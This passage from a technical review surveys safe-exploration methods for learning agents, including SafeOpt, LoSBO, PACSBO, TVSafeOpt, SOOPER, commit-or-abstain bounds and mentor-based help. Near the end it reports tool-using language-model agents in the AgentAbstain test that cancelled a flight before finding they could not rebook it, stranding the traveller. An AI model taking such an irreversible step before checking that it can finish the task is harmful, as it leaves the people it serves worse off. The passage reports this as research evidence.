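steps. This is about 13 steps for ε = 0.1 and 138 for ε = 0.01. At 20 km/h, 13 steps take the car 3.7 metres, nearly half the distance to the obstacle, so 0.1 is a more sensible starting point for the car than 0.01.

Engineers with earlier data can choose the ε that makes those data most probable under the model. Bogunovic and colleagues did this for the temperature sensors, using three days of readings, and found ε = 0.03. Nobody has readings from an unforeseen emergency, but engineers could fit ε to simulated approaches to many kinds of obstacles.

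Overestimating ε is probably better than underestimating it. When the true ε was 0.01, Bogunovic and colleagues found that regret rose only slowly as the agent overestimated it. A slight underestimate did no harm, but beyond a certain point regret rose quickly, and assuming no change at all gave the worst result. However, these tests did not include crashes. The pendulum shows that too much forgetting can send an agent back to dangerous actions, which does far more harm than a little extra regret.

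The rate also depends on how often the agent observes. If it observes only every Δ steps, Mandl and Kekkonen give the change between observations as

ε_Δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^Δ

so halving the camera's frame rate raises an ε of 0.1 to 0.19. When trials take different lengths of time, Imamura and colleagues let results fade with the time that has passed, not with the number of trials.

For a car approaching a parked obstacle, it may be better to discount old data by how far the car has travelled since collecting it than by how much time has passed. Data from two seconds ago is still reliable if the car has stopped, but a car at 50 km/h has moved 28 metres since then. Engineers could also give the model the distance to the obstacle as an input, so that it learns how the effect of each action depends on distance. Old data would then need less discounting, but the system would require the obstacle's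 location.

### When old data should be kept

When changes repeat, an agent can learn the pattern once and use it from then on. Bardou and Thiran (2025), in *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, compared two kinds of function that change equally fast from one step to the next, one repeating a fixed pattern and the other continually changing in new ways. The same confidence-bound search had an average regret that shrank towards zero on the first kind but levelled off on the second. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this levelling off when observations are noisy and part of the change is new.

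Smooth decay discards recurring patterns. With ε = 0.03 and a reading every ten minutes, the correlation with the same time yesterday is 0.97^72, or 0.11. If a building warms up every afternoon, though, yesterday afternoon's reading may be more useful than this morning's. To use that reading, the model needs a kernel that rises again at a lag of 24 hours. With such a kernel, a delivery robot could learn that a certain ramp is icy on cold mornings.

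An agent should also remember rare disasters for longer, because it may see a dangerous result only once. The optimistic car in the example was ready to repeat its near miss after 1.2 seconds. Engineers could store such results separately and let them expire only when the agent has evidence that the danger has passed. If the results never expired, the agent might avoid a safe lane long after the lorry has gone.

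A given braking force has about the same effect on the car's speed at 8 metres as at 2, but a very different effect on the reconstruction error. A-EMS learns only the combined effect, so its age penalty applies to both. An agent with separate models for the car's motion and the scene could keep years of data about braking and forget within a second how the vending machine looked from further away.

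## Can an agent try new responses and stay safe?

An acquisition function can lead an agent to try a dangerous action. Weighting each action by its chance of being safe makes this rarer but, as Papaspyros and colleagues found, doesn't prevent it. A stricter approach lets the agent explore only actions it can show to be safe.

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their examples is a doctor looking for the best electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal injury. Some settings are painful or harmful, so the doctor starts with one known to be safe and moves gradually to similar ones.

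### From one safe action to several

Each action x has an outcome f(x), which the agent can only measure with some noise. The action is safe if f(x) is at least h, a limit that engineers choose. SafeOpt also needs a starting set of safe actions and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast outcomes change from one action to another:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

At every step, SafeOpt does the following:

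1. It uses a Gaussian process to compute a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each action. These are the predicted mean minus and plus b standard deviations, where b is the *confidence factor*. If an earlier step gave a tighter bound, SafeOpt keeps that one.
2. It adds an action x′ to the *safe set* if some action x already in the set has ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.
3. It finds the *expanders*, the safe actions for which a good result could bring a new action into the set. For these, u(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside it.
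4. It finds the *maximisers*, the safe actions that could still be the best. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
5. It tries the expander or maximiser with the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose a car on a test track returns to the same spot after each try. It can set its steering in steps of 0.1 from 0 (full left) to 1 (full right). The outcome is a safety score, and any score below 0 is unsafe. L is 20, so the score changes by at most 2 points for each 0.1 of steering. At first, the safe set contains only 0.5. The model has the kernel and noise from the earlier steering example, but its starting standard deviation is 2. The value of b is also 2.

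| Try | Steering | Score | Lower bound | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

After the first try, the score at 0.5 is at least 2.2. The scores at 0.4 and 0.6 can be at most 2 points lower, so both are safe. The score at 0.7 could be as low as −1.8, so the agent still excludes 0.7.

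The car never tries 0.6, although it is safe. After the second try, the upper bound for 0.6 is only 1.7. Showing that 0.7 is safe would take a score of 2 at 0.6, and the car already knows that 0.4 scores at least 4.1. On the fourth try, the car chooses 0.1 although it can't be the best action, because a high enough score there would have shown that full left is safe too. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the safe action with the highest upper bound. This rule sometimes skipped low-scoring actions at the edge of the safe set and got stuck.

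If steering hard right at 0.9 scored 8 points, the car would never try it, because it can't get past 0.7. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt comes close to the best action it can reach by safe steps. That action may be much worse than the best one overall.

People seem to search in a similar order. In a 2016 experiment, Schulz and colleagues asked participants to find the highest value of an unknown function while avoiding values below a limit. The participants seemed to check first which choices were safe and then look for the best of those.

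### The shortcut in the confidence factor

SafeOpt is safe only if the true outcomes lie between its bounds, so the confidence factor b has to be large enough. The original proof uses

b² = 2B + 300 · γ · ln³(t/δ)

where t is the number of tries, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, γ is the maximum information gain and B limits how irregular the function can be. With ten tries, a 1% probability of failure and γ = 1, b is more than 310. Even an action that the car had just tested would then have bounds about 31 points above and below its measured score, so the car could never add anything to its safe set.

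Researchers therefore use much smaller values. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) sets the factor to 2 and uses no Lipschitz constant. The proof of safety does not apply when such shortcuts are used, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants used one.

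Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions, with the factor fixed at 2. On the worst function, SafeOpt tried something unsafe in 28.62% of runs. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95%, but an engineer who fixes the factor at 2 can't tell beforehand which kind of function the agent will face.

### A smoothness bound that nobody knows

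Newer proofs allow a much smaller factor, roughly

b = B + a term for the noise

so the main difficulty is now B. It has to be at least as large as the function's *norm*, a single number that measures how large and how irregular the function is relative to the kernel. (The full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm.) If a function is a sum of kernel curves with heights α_i and centres x_i, then

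norm² = Σ Σ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)

With the kernel from the steering example, scaled to a height of 1, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Subtracting a bump of height 10 at 0.4 from an equal bump at 0.3 gives a function that rises to about 3 and then drops to about −3. Its norm is √(100 + 100 − 2 × 88.25) = 4.8. Its values are no further from zero than the single bump's, but its norm is higher because it changes faster.

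The norm depends on the whole function, including the parts the agent has never tried. Measurements can set a lower limit on the norm but not an upper one, because the function could always dip sharply between two measurements. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit.

They also tested what happens when B is wrong. The functions in the table have a norm of 10. Performance is the agent's progress from the safety limit (0%) to the function's highest value (100%). The last row is for LoSBO, their own method.

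| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, factor fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

With the correct B, SafeOpt was safe in every run, but in nearly a third of the runs it couldn't add any action to its starting set, which leaves an agent with only its fallback. Setting B very high for safety is therefore impractical.

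### Safety from a rate limit alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. After it tries x₁ and measures y₁, it adds every action x for which

y₁ − E − L · |x − x₁| ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line: the true outcome at x₁ is at least y₁ − E, and the outcome at x can be lower than that by at most L · |x − x₁|. The Gaussian process still helps to choose the next try, but a bad prediction can waste a try without making it unsafe. Engineers can therefore set the confidence factor to 2, or to anything else that works well.

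LoSBO still needs a safe starting set and correct values for L and E. If the car in the steering example used L = 20 but the true value were 30, it would add 0.4 to its safe set after the first try, although the score there could be 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2024), a summary for control engineers, suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An agent can't simply measure L by experiment, because those experiments would also have to be safe.

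A rate limit has the advantage that engineers can reason about it. They may know how much a car's stopping distance can change when the brake pressure changes by 1%, but nobody has an intuition for the norm of a function. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to on some unusual functions, although they found none in their tests.

### Estimating the norm from data

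Another approach is to keep the norm and estimate it during the search. *PACSBO*, by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), uses a small neural network to estimate the norm from the measurements so far. It then checks the estimate by generating many random functions that agree with the measurements, apart from noise. PACSBO accepts the estimate if this is at least as high as the functions' average norm plus a margin for chance. Otherwise, it generates more functions, and if the estimate is still too low, it multiplies the estimate by a safety factor.

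In an example with a true norm of 1, the guess had to be above 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The method is most cautious when it has the least data. This is sensible, but it slows down the first few tries, which may be all an agent gets in an emergency.

PACSBO assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. Both conditions could easily hold in an unforeseen emergency. They used PACSBO to tune the controller of a real inverted pendulum without a failure in 15 samples, but left a proof of safety to later work.

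*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplied that proof for a method that replaces the average with a more cautious estimate. The method generates 1,000 random functions, sets aside those with the highest norms (up to almost 80 with the paper's settings) and uses the highest norm that remains. In a test on 200 functions, it underestimated the norm of only two.

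With these settings, the proof establishes with 99% confidence that a whole search has at least a 0.9 × 0.99 = 89% probability of being safe. The actual results were better, but a guarantee that allows one search in nine to go wrong is weak for a car. The guarantee also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Engineers choose how to generate the random functions, so the true function's norm may not follow that distribution. According to the paper, this assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function.

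Its method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested actions. This helps because functions are often least smooth where they are unsafe. For example, if a machine's error is multiplied by a at every step, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps when a = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 when a = 1.0001. An agent that stays well below a = 1 doesn't need a norm that also covers the rapid growth above it.

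On the real pendulum, the new method improved the controller over 30 tries, all of them safe. But the search started from settings that already kept the pendulum upright, and the pendulum itself didn't change during the search.

### A safe set that can shrink

In SafeOpt, an action that enters the safe set never leaves it, which is dangerous if conditions change. TVSafeOpt, from *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* by Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), gives its Gaussian process time as an extra input, so that old results lose influence. It also subtracts a margin for change. At step t, an action x′ is in the safe set only if some action x from the previous set has

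ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| − L_t ≥ 0

Here the safety limit is 0, and L_t is the most any outcome can change before the next step. Bounds from earlier steps also widen by L_t at each step.

In the steering example, suppose the score of any action can change by up to 0.5 points per step. After the first try, the lower bound for action 0.5 is 2.2. For actions 0.4 and 0.6, the condition gives 2.2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so neither is safe any longer, and the car can only repeat 0.5. If four more steps passed without a new measurement, the old lower bound would fall to 0.2, which is less than the margin. Even action 0.5 would then no longer count as safe, unless the Gaussian process gave a better bound.

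Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem in which the safe region moves back and forth, so the starting point is sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt kept treating the starting point as safe, while TVSafeOpt stopped doing so when the point became unsafe. TVSafeOpt's regret was also 77.3% lower, so the added safety did not worsen performance in this test. Their second test simulated three gas compressors that share a changing workload while they wear out. The table compares TVSafeOpt's results in that test with those of SafeOpt and a conventional method that uses a simplified model of the compressors.

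| TVSafeOpt compared with | Unsafe decisions in its safe sets | Share of the truly safe region covered | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 73.9% fewer | 40.0% less | 74.9% more |
| Conventional method | 97.6% fewer | 61.4% less | 208.1% more |

To get this extra safety, TVSafeOpt had to exclude many safe decisions because, Li and colleagues explain, the compressors' workload changed a lot between steps. Its safe sets still included some unsafe decisions, so at least one condition of its safety proof probably didn't hold. The tests also don't show how much of the improvement came from the margin. In the moving-region test, for example, SafeOpt's model had no time input, and adding one might have helped it even without a margin.

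TVSafeOpt stops if its safe set becomes empty. A compressor station can then call an operator or go back to its usual settings, but a moving car still has to choose an action.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

SafeOpt and its variants treat each try as an experiment that doesn't affect the next one. Sui and colleagues chose this simplification because it allows stronger guarantees. But each action of a car or robot changes its position, so an action that is harmless in itself may lead to a place with no safe way out.

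Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) deal with sequences of actions in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that engineers have trained in simulation or on recorded data. This *prior policy* is safe but slow or otherwise mediocre. A second policy learns to do better, and SOOPER checks each action that it proposes. The action goes ahead only if

cost so far + predicted future cost < budget

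The cost measures harm, such as contact with obstacles. To predict the future cost, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, and adds a penalty for uncertainty. The full formula also discounts later costs. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. The predicted future cost of an action is 3, and the uncertainty adds 4, for a total of 11, so the prior policy takes over. After more experience, the uncertainty adds only 2, which brings the total to 9, and the agent may try the action. The set of permitted behaviour therefore grows as the agent learns, much as SafeOpt's safe set does.

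SOOPER applies a penalty wherever its model is uncertain, so it can hand over control even where nothing has gone wrong yet. Recovery RL, by contrast, relies on recorded violations.

The learning policy trains inside a learned model of the world, where a crash does no damage. A training run ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the learning policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely do better on its own. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations that the model can't yet predict well.

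Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the machine moved differently from the one used to train the prior policy. SOOPER stayed within the safety budget on all five and did at least as well as the other methods that also stayed within it. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, where it chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simple simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout.

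This is good evidence that an agent can learn safely on fast hardware when its starting policy is sound. But the budget limits the expected total cost of a run, so it doesn't rule out an occasional collision. The researchers also reset the car after each run, whereas an emergency is one continuous run. They leave stricter limits on particular states, and learning without resets, for future work.

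The proof behind SOOPER also assumes a known limit on the norm of the function that describes how the machine moves, which Fiedler and colleagues found nobody can determine in practice. The working version instead trains several neural networks and uses the differences between their predictions to measure uncertainty. This worked well in the tests, but the proof doesn't cover cases where all the networks make the same mistake.

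### When the starting assumptions are wrong

Each of these methods relies on what engineers know before the search starts. In an unforeseen situation, that knowledge may be wrong, and the agent may have no way to check it.

The starting set is the most important part. Hard braking would normally be a safe starting action for the car in front of the vending machine, but not with ice on the road or a lorry close behind. If the machine is only 1 metre away, no action may be safe. SafeOpt's guarantee does not cover such cases, because it assumes that every action in the starting set is safe. SOOPER likewise assumes that its prior policy is safe under the real conditions.

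Limits on the rate of change can be wrong too. For example, a coasting car's error-rate grows roughly as 1/d³ as the distance d to the obstacle shrinks, so the error-rate changes at a speed proportional to 1/d⁴. If engineers fitted TVSafeOpt's margin for change at 8 metres, the margin would need to be 16 times larger at 4 metres.

The error-rate also can't serve as the safety score, because it can fall while the car is still about to hit something. To apply SafeOpt, the car would need to measure something like its clearance from the obstacle, which requires knowing where the obstacle is. Clearance also has the advantage of changing gradually with steering. A score that recorded only whether the car crashed could jump with the slightest turn of the wheel, and no Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump.

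Some of what engineers know remains true in an emergency they didn't foresee. A new kind of obstacle doesn't change how fast the steering can turn or how much grip dry tyres have, so a generous rate limit based on such facts may still hold. Engineers who are unsure of L or the margin should choose high values, because if either is too low, the agent may count a dangerous action as safe and try it. If the values are too high, the agent will explore little or not at all and stay with its starting actions, as it would with an ordinary fallback.

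Safe exploration is most useful when the agent has some time and a safe state to return to. If a drone's motors have weakened but it can still hover, it can start with small movements around the hover, measure how it responds and gradually extend them. If its limits are too cautious, it keeps hovering until it has to land. The car in front of the vending machine has only 1.4 seconds and can't return to its starting state between tries. Its safe set would contain hard braking and perhaps a few similar actions, and if braking failed, these methods would provide no other options.

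## When should an agent not experiment at all?

SafeOpt starts from an action that engineers know to be safe. Without a known safe action, an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to lasting reward and the other to lasting ruin. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the *Heaven or Hell problem* in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

Suppose the agent has T steps. Its first action takes it either to Heaven, where it earns 1 point on every later step, or to Hell, where it earns nothing. It can never leave either one. Action A leads to Heaven in one possible world, and action B does in another. The agent has no data that distinguish the two worlds, so it picks A with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the world where A is right and p(T − 1) in the other. The two regrets add up to T − 1, so at least one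 of them is (T − 1)/2 or more, whatever p is. An acquisition function doesn't help, because both actions have the same prediction and the same uncertainty.

Any guarantee of success therefore needs a further assumption. Most theory assumes that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because the environment resets or because every state is reachable from every other. Some papers compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues argue that neither approach suits a self-driving car, because good driving after a crash can't make up for it. The remaining options are to give the agent prior knowledge or someone to ask.

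### Commit or abstain

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) assume very little prior knowledge. In each round, the agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It then either *commits*, following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstains*, taking a harmless default that always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 point, but its losses have no limit. The agent finds out what committing earns in a round only if it commits.

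The point x = 0 stands for a completely familiar situation, and the distance ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar an input is. Committing has a positive reward at 0, and, as in SafeOpt, a Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the reward can change with distance. If the reward is 1 at the familiar point and L is 1, the reward at a distance of 10 could be anything from −9 to 1. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than one that picks the better option in every round.

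### Committing first can cost an infinite amount

Many learning algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can be disastrous when losses have no limit. For example, suppose the reward for committing on an input x is 1 − ‖x‖, where the distance ‖x‖ is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

1. At distance d, committing earns 1 − d and abstaining earns 0, so a commit has a regret of d − 1.
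2. The average distance is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and has no limit.
3. An agent that always commits in the first round therefore has infinite expected regret in that round.
4. Regret is never negative, so good choices later can't reduce the total.

The same argument works for any distribution of inputs with an infinite average distance. It also works if the agent abstains for a fixed number of rounds before its first blind commit, or commits blindly with some fixed probability.

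With a camera, the expected loss is finite in practice, because two images of 12,288 values between 0 and 255 are at most about 28,000 apart. Rare inputs can still account for much of it. If the distances in the example stopped at 16,384, those above 1,000 would occur only once in 512 rounds but would make up more than a third of the average.

### When every input is unfamiliar

An agent that always abstains avoids these losses but may miss a large reward. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T from the familiar point. In a mild world, committing always earns 1. In a harsh world, it earns 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for these inputs. At the familiar point, committing earns 1 in both worlds.

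1. Until the agent commits, it sees only the zero reward for abstaining, so it behaves the same way in both worlds.
2. If it ever commits, its first commit has a regret of LT − 1 in the harsh world.
3. If it never commits, it misses T points in the mild world.
4. If a fair coin decides which world is real, the expected regret is at least half of whichever is smaller, LT − 1 or T.

The agent's regret is therefore at least that high in at least one of the worlds. This lower bound grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can make the regret per round shrink towards zero in every world. With L = 1 and T = 30, the agent loses at least 14.5 points on average.

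Although this rules out a guarantee, experimenting can still be a reasonable gamble. With the same numbers, an agent that tries committing once and continues if it goes well gains 30 points in the mild world and loses 29 in the harsh one. It comes out ahead on average if the mild world is more than 49% likely. With L = 10, the possible loss rises to 299 points, and the mild world has to be more than 91% likely. In an unforeseen situation the agent has no good way to estimate that probability, so it has little reason to experiment when the possible loss is very large.

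### Abstaining outside a trusted radius

Some inputs are usually closer to the familiar point, and there the agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar point and covers it with small cubes of side w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If a new input falls outside these cubes, the agent abstains.
3. If the input falls inside a cube, the agent looks up the average reward of its earlier commits there. It abstains if average + γ + L√n · w < 0. The margin γ allows for noise and shrinks as the agent collects data, and the last term allows for differences within the cube.
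4. Otherwise, the agent commits and updates the cube's average.

Inside the radius this rule is quite bold, because the agent keeps committing until it has enough data to establish that committing is harmful. For example, with 1,000 rounds, one dimension, L = 1, a noise variance of 1 and the reward 1 − ‖x‖, the radius is 6.9 and each "cube" is an interval 0.1 long. At a distance of 3, commits earn about −2 on average. With the usual value for a constant that the paper leaves open, the agent needs 16 of them before it abstains there permanently, for a total loss of 32 points. At a distance of 6.5, each commit loses about 5.5 points and the agent needs only two.

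This could be acceptable for a factory machine that sometimes spoils a part, but not for a car if each harmful commit were a collision. The suggested radius also doesn't depend on L, so if L were 100, a single commit near the edge could lose almost 700 points. Engineers who suspect that harm grows quickly with distance should choose a smaller radius.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run of their model can make up for any error, because any finite loss eventually becomes small. But a crash can wreck a real car permanently. They also assume that inputs are independent of one another and unaffected by the agent's choices. Successive images from a car approaching an obstacle violate both assumptions.

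### The bound in 2 and in 12,288 dimensions

The algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ² describes the noise. The last term is the reward that the agent may miss by abstaining outside the radius. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share of inputs outside shrinks as T grows, so the total regret grows more slowly than T.

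The leading exponent, (n + 1)/(n + 2), determines how quickly the agent benefits from experience. In 2 dimensions it is 3/4, so over 10,000 rounds T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 raw pixel values, which makes the exponent 12,289/12,290, or 0.99992. Over the same 10,000 rounds, T raised to that power is more than 9,990, or almost 1 per round. The table shows how much longer a run must be to halve this part of the regret per round, leaving out the logarithms.

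| Dimensions n | Exponent | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.750 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.917 | 4,096 times |
| 12,288 | 0.99992 | about 10^3,700 times |

The guarantee is useless when the inputs are raw pixels. Even in 2 dimensions, the logarithms are a serious problem. An agent that always abstained would never lose more than T, and if every constant were 1, the bound would drop below T only after about 10²⁰ rounds.

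The cautious algorithm did much better than its bound in Liaw and Plaut's simulations, which use one dimension and up to 500,000 rounds. A standard algorithm that explores without caution also did well when extreme inputs were very rare. When extreme inputs were common and committing on them was harmful, the standard algorithm did terribly, while the cautious one learned where to commit. Caution therefore mattered only when the agent met very unfamiliar inputs and its learned policy failed on them, as in an unforeseen emergency. However, these simulations are far simpler than driving on a real road.

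### Asking a mentor

A mentor makes the Heaven or Hell problem easy, provided that the mentor knows the way to Heaven. In Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, the agent stores situations in which it asked for help, together with what the mentor did. At each step:

1. A learning rule proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If this situation is further away than a threshold ε, or if there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the case.
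4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also occasionally asks at random so that the learning rule keeps improving. It has no stored cases at the start, so it asks before it can take the road to Hell.

This works only if experience carries over between similar situations, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then

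|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

For example, if L is 0.1 per metre and the nearest known case is half a metre away, reusing the mentor's action from that case changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues compare a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a distance based on size alone, and a suitable distance measure would have to treat the two spots as very different.

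The paper guarantees that the agent's expected total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most an amount of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring a logarithm and some constants, and that the number of requests has the same exponent. Both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average shortfall and the share of steps with a request approach zero. In 2 dimensions the exponent is 5/6, so if the constants were 1, a run of a million steps would need about 100,000 requests, or one every ten steps. With raw pixels, which have far more dimensions, the agent would ask almost all the time.

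The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as all rules of the form "brake when the obstacle is closer than d metres". Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without this restriction, there are situations in which any agent that asks for help on only a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

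That earlier paper also explains why a low average risk is not enough. The chance of surviving a run is the product of the chances of surviving each step, so an agent that is 99% safe at every step has only a 74% chance of surviving 30 steps. The paper's goal is for the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

### Pessimism about unknown dangers

An agent can also decide when to ask by considering how the world might work. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps many world-models, each with a probability based on the data so far. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

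Suppose an agent can stop, which is worth 0.5 in every model, or proceed.

| Model's probability | Value of proceeding |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0 |

Proceeding is worth 0.78 on average. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the two most probable models, and the worst result of proceeding is 0.8, so it proceeds. With β = 0.95, it considers all three, and the worst result is 0, so it stops. The agent asks the mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do clearly better than this worst-case value, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

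Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody tells it which events are bad. For any such event, the collection includes a model that matches the real world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can refute this model before the event, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps taking it into account and avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

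The required β can be extreme. If the model with the disaster has a starting probability of 0.1%, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999. The argument also applies to harmless new events, so this agent would tend to leave a runaway lorry's first use of a gravel escape lane to its mentor. The proof doesn't give a time by which the agent matches the mentor, and the calculations are intractable except with very simple collections of models. Plaut and colleagues replaced the world-models with distances between situations, which are much easier to compute, and obtained explicit rates for regret and requests to the mentor.

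### When help comes too late

In all of these proofs the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but real people are slower. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, and at the same time they checked the robot's labels for objects. In one condition the robot asked for help by fixed rules, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In another it used a policy trained on 134 simulated missions to recognise when help was likely to be useful. The table gives averages for ten-minute sessions.

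| | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from request to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored more with fewer interruptions, which is good evidence that agents can learn when to ask. But the difference in recovery time could be due to chance, and even an 11-second recovery is far too slow for the car, which has only 1.4 seconds.

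One reply is that the agent can abstain first and ask for help afterwards. One reason Liaw and Plaut give for studying agents without a mentor is that an agent may have to stay safe on its own until help arrives. The car, for example, would brake hard and then call an operator. This works only if the agent has a safe way to wait, which AESOP also needs while its language model runs.

### When abstaining does harm

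In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining always has a reward of 0, but stopping on a freeway can cause a collision. If engineers know the reward for abstaining, they can subtract it from the reward for acting. Suppose stopping is worth −5 and continuing −3. Continuing then has a relative reward of 2, so the agent should continue, although both options are bad. If nobody knows the reward for either option, the agent again faces the Heaven or Hell problem.

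An agent can also do harm by stopping halfway. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that act through software tools, for example to change a travel booking. Some cancelled a flight before discovering that they couldn't rebook it as instructed. They reported the problem, but the traveller was left with no flight. An agent should therefore check that it can finish a plan before it takes the first irreversible step, just as a car needs to check that it can complete a lane change before starting one.

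The test consisted of 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. Of 17 models current in May 2026, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at declining them, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be better at judging when not to act.

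Simply telling an agent that it can quit when it lacks confidence can make it safer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave this explicit instruction to agents based on 12 language models. Safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Quitting is probably easier in these tasks than in a moving vehicle, where the agent has to keep control while it waits.

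### Measuring the distance to an image

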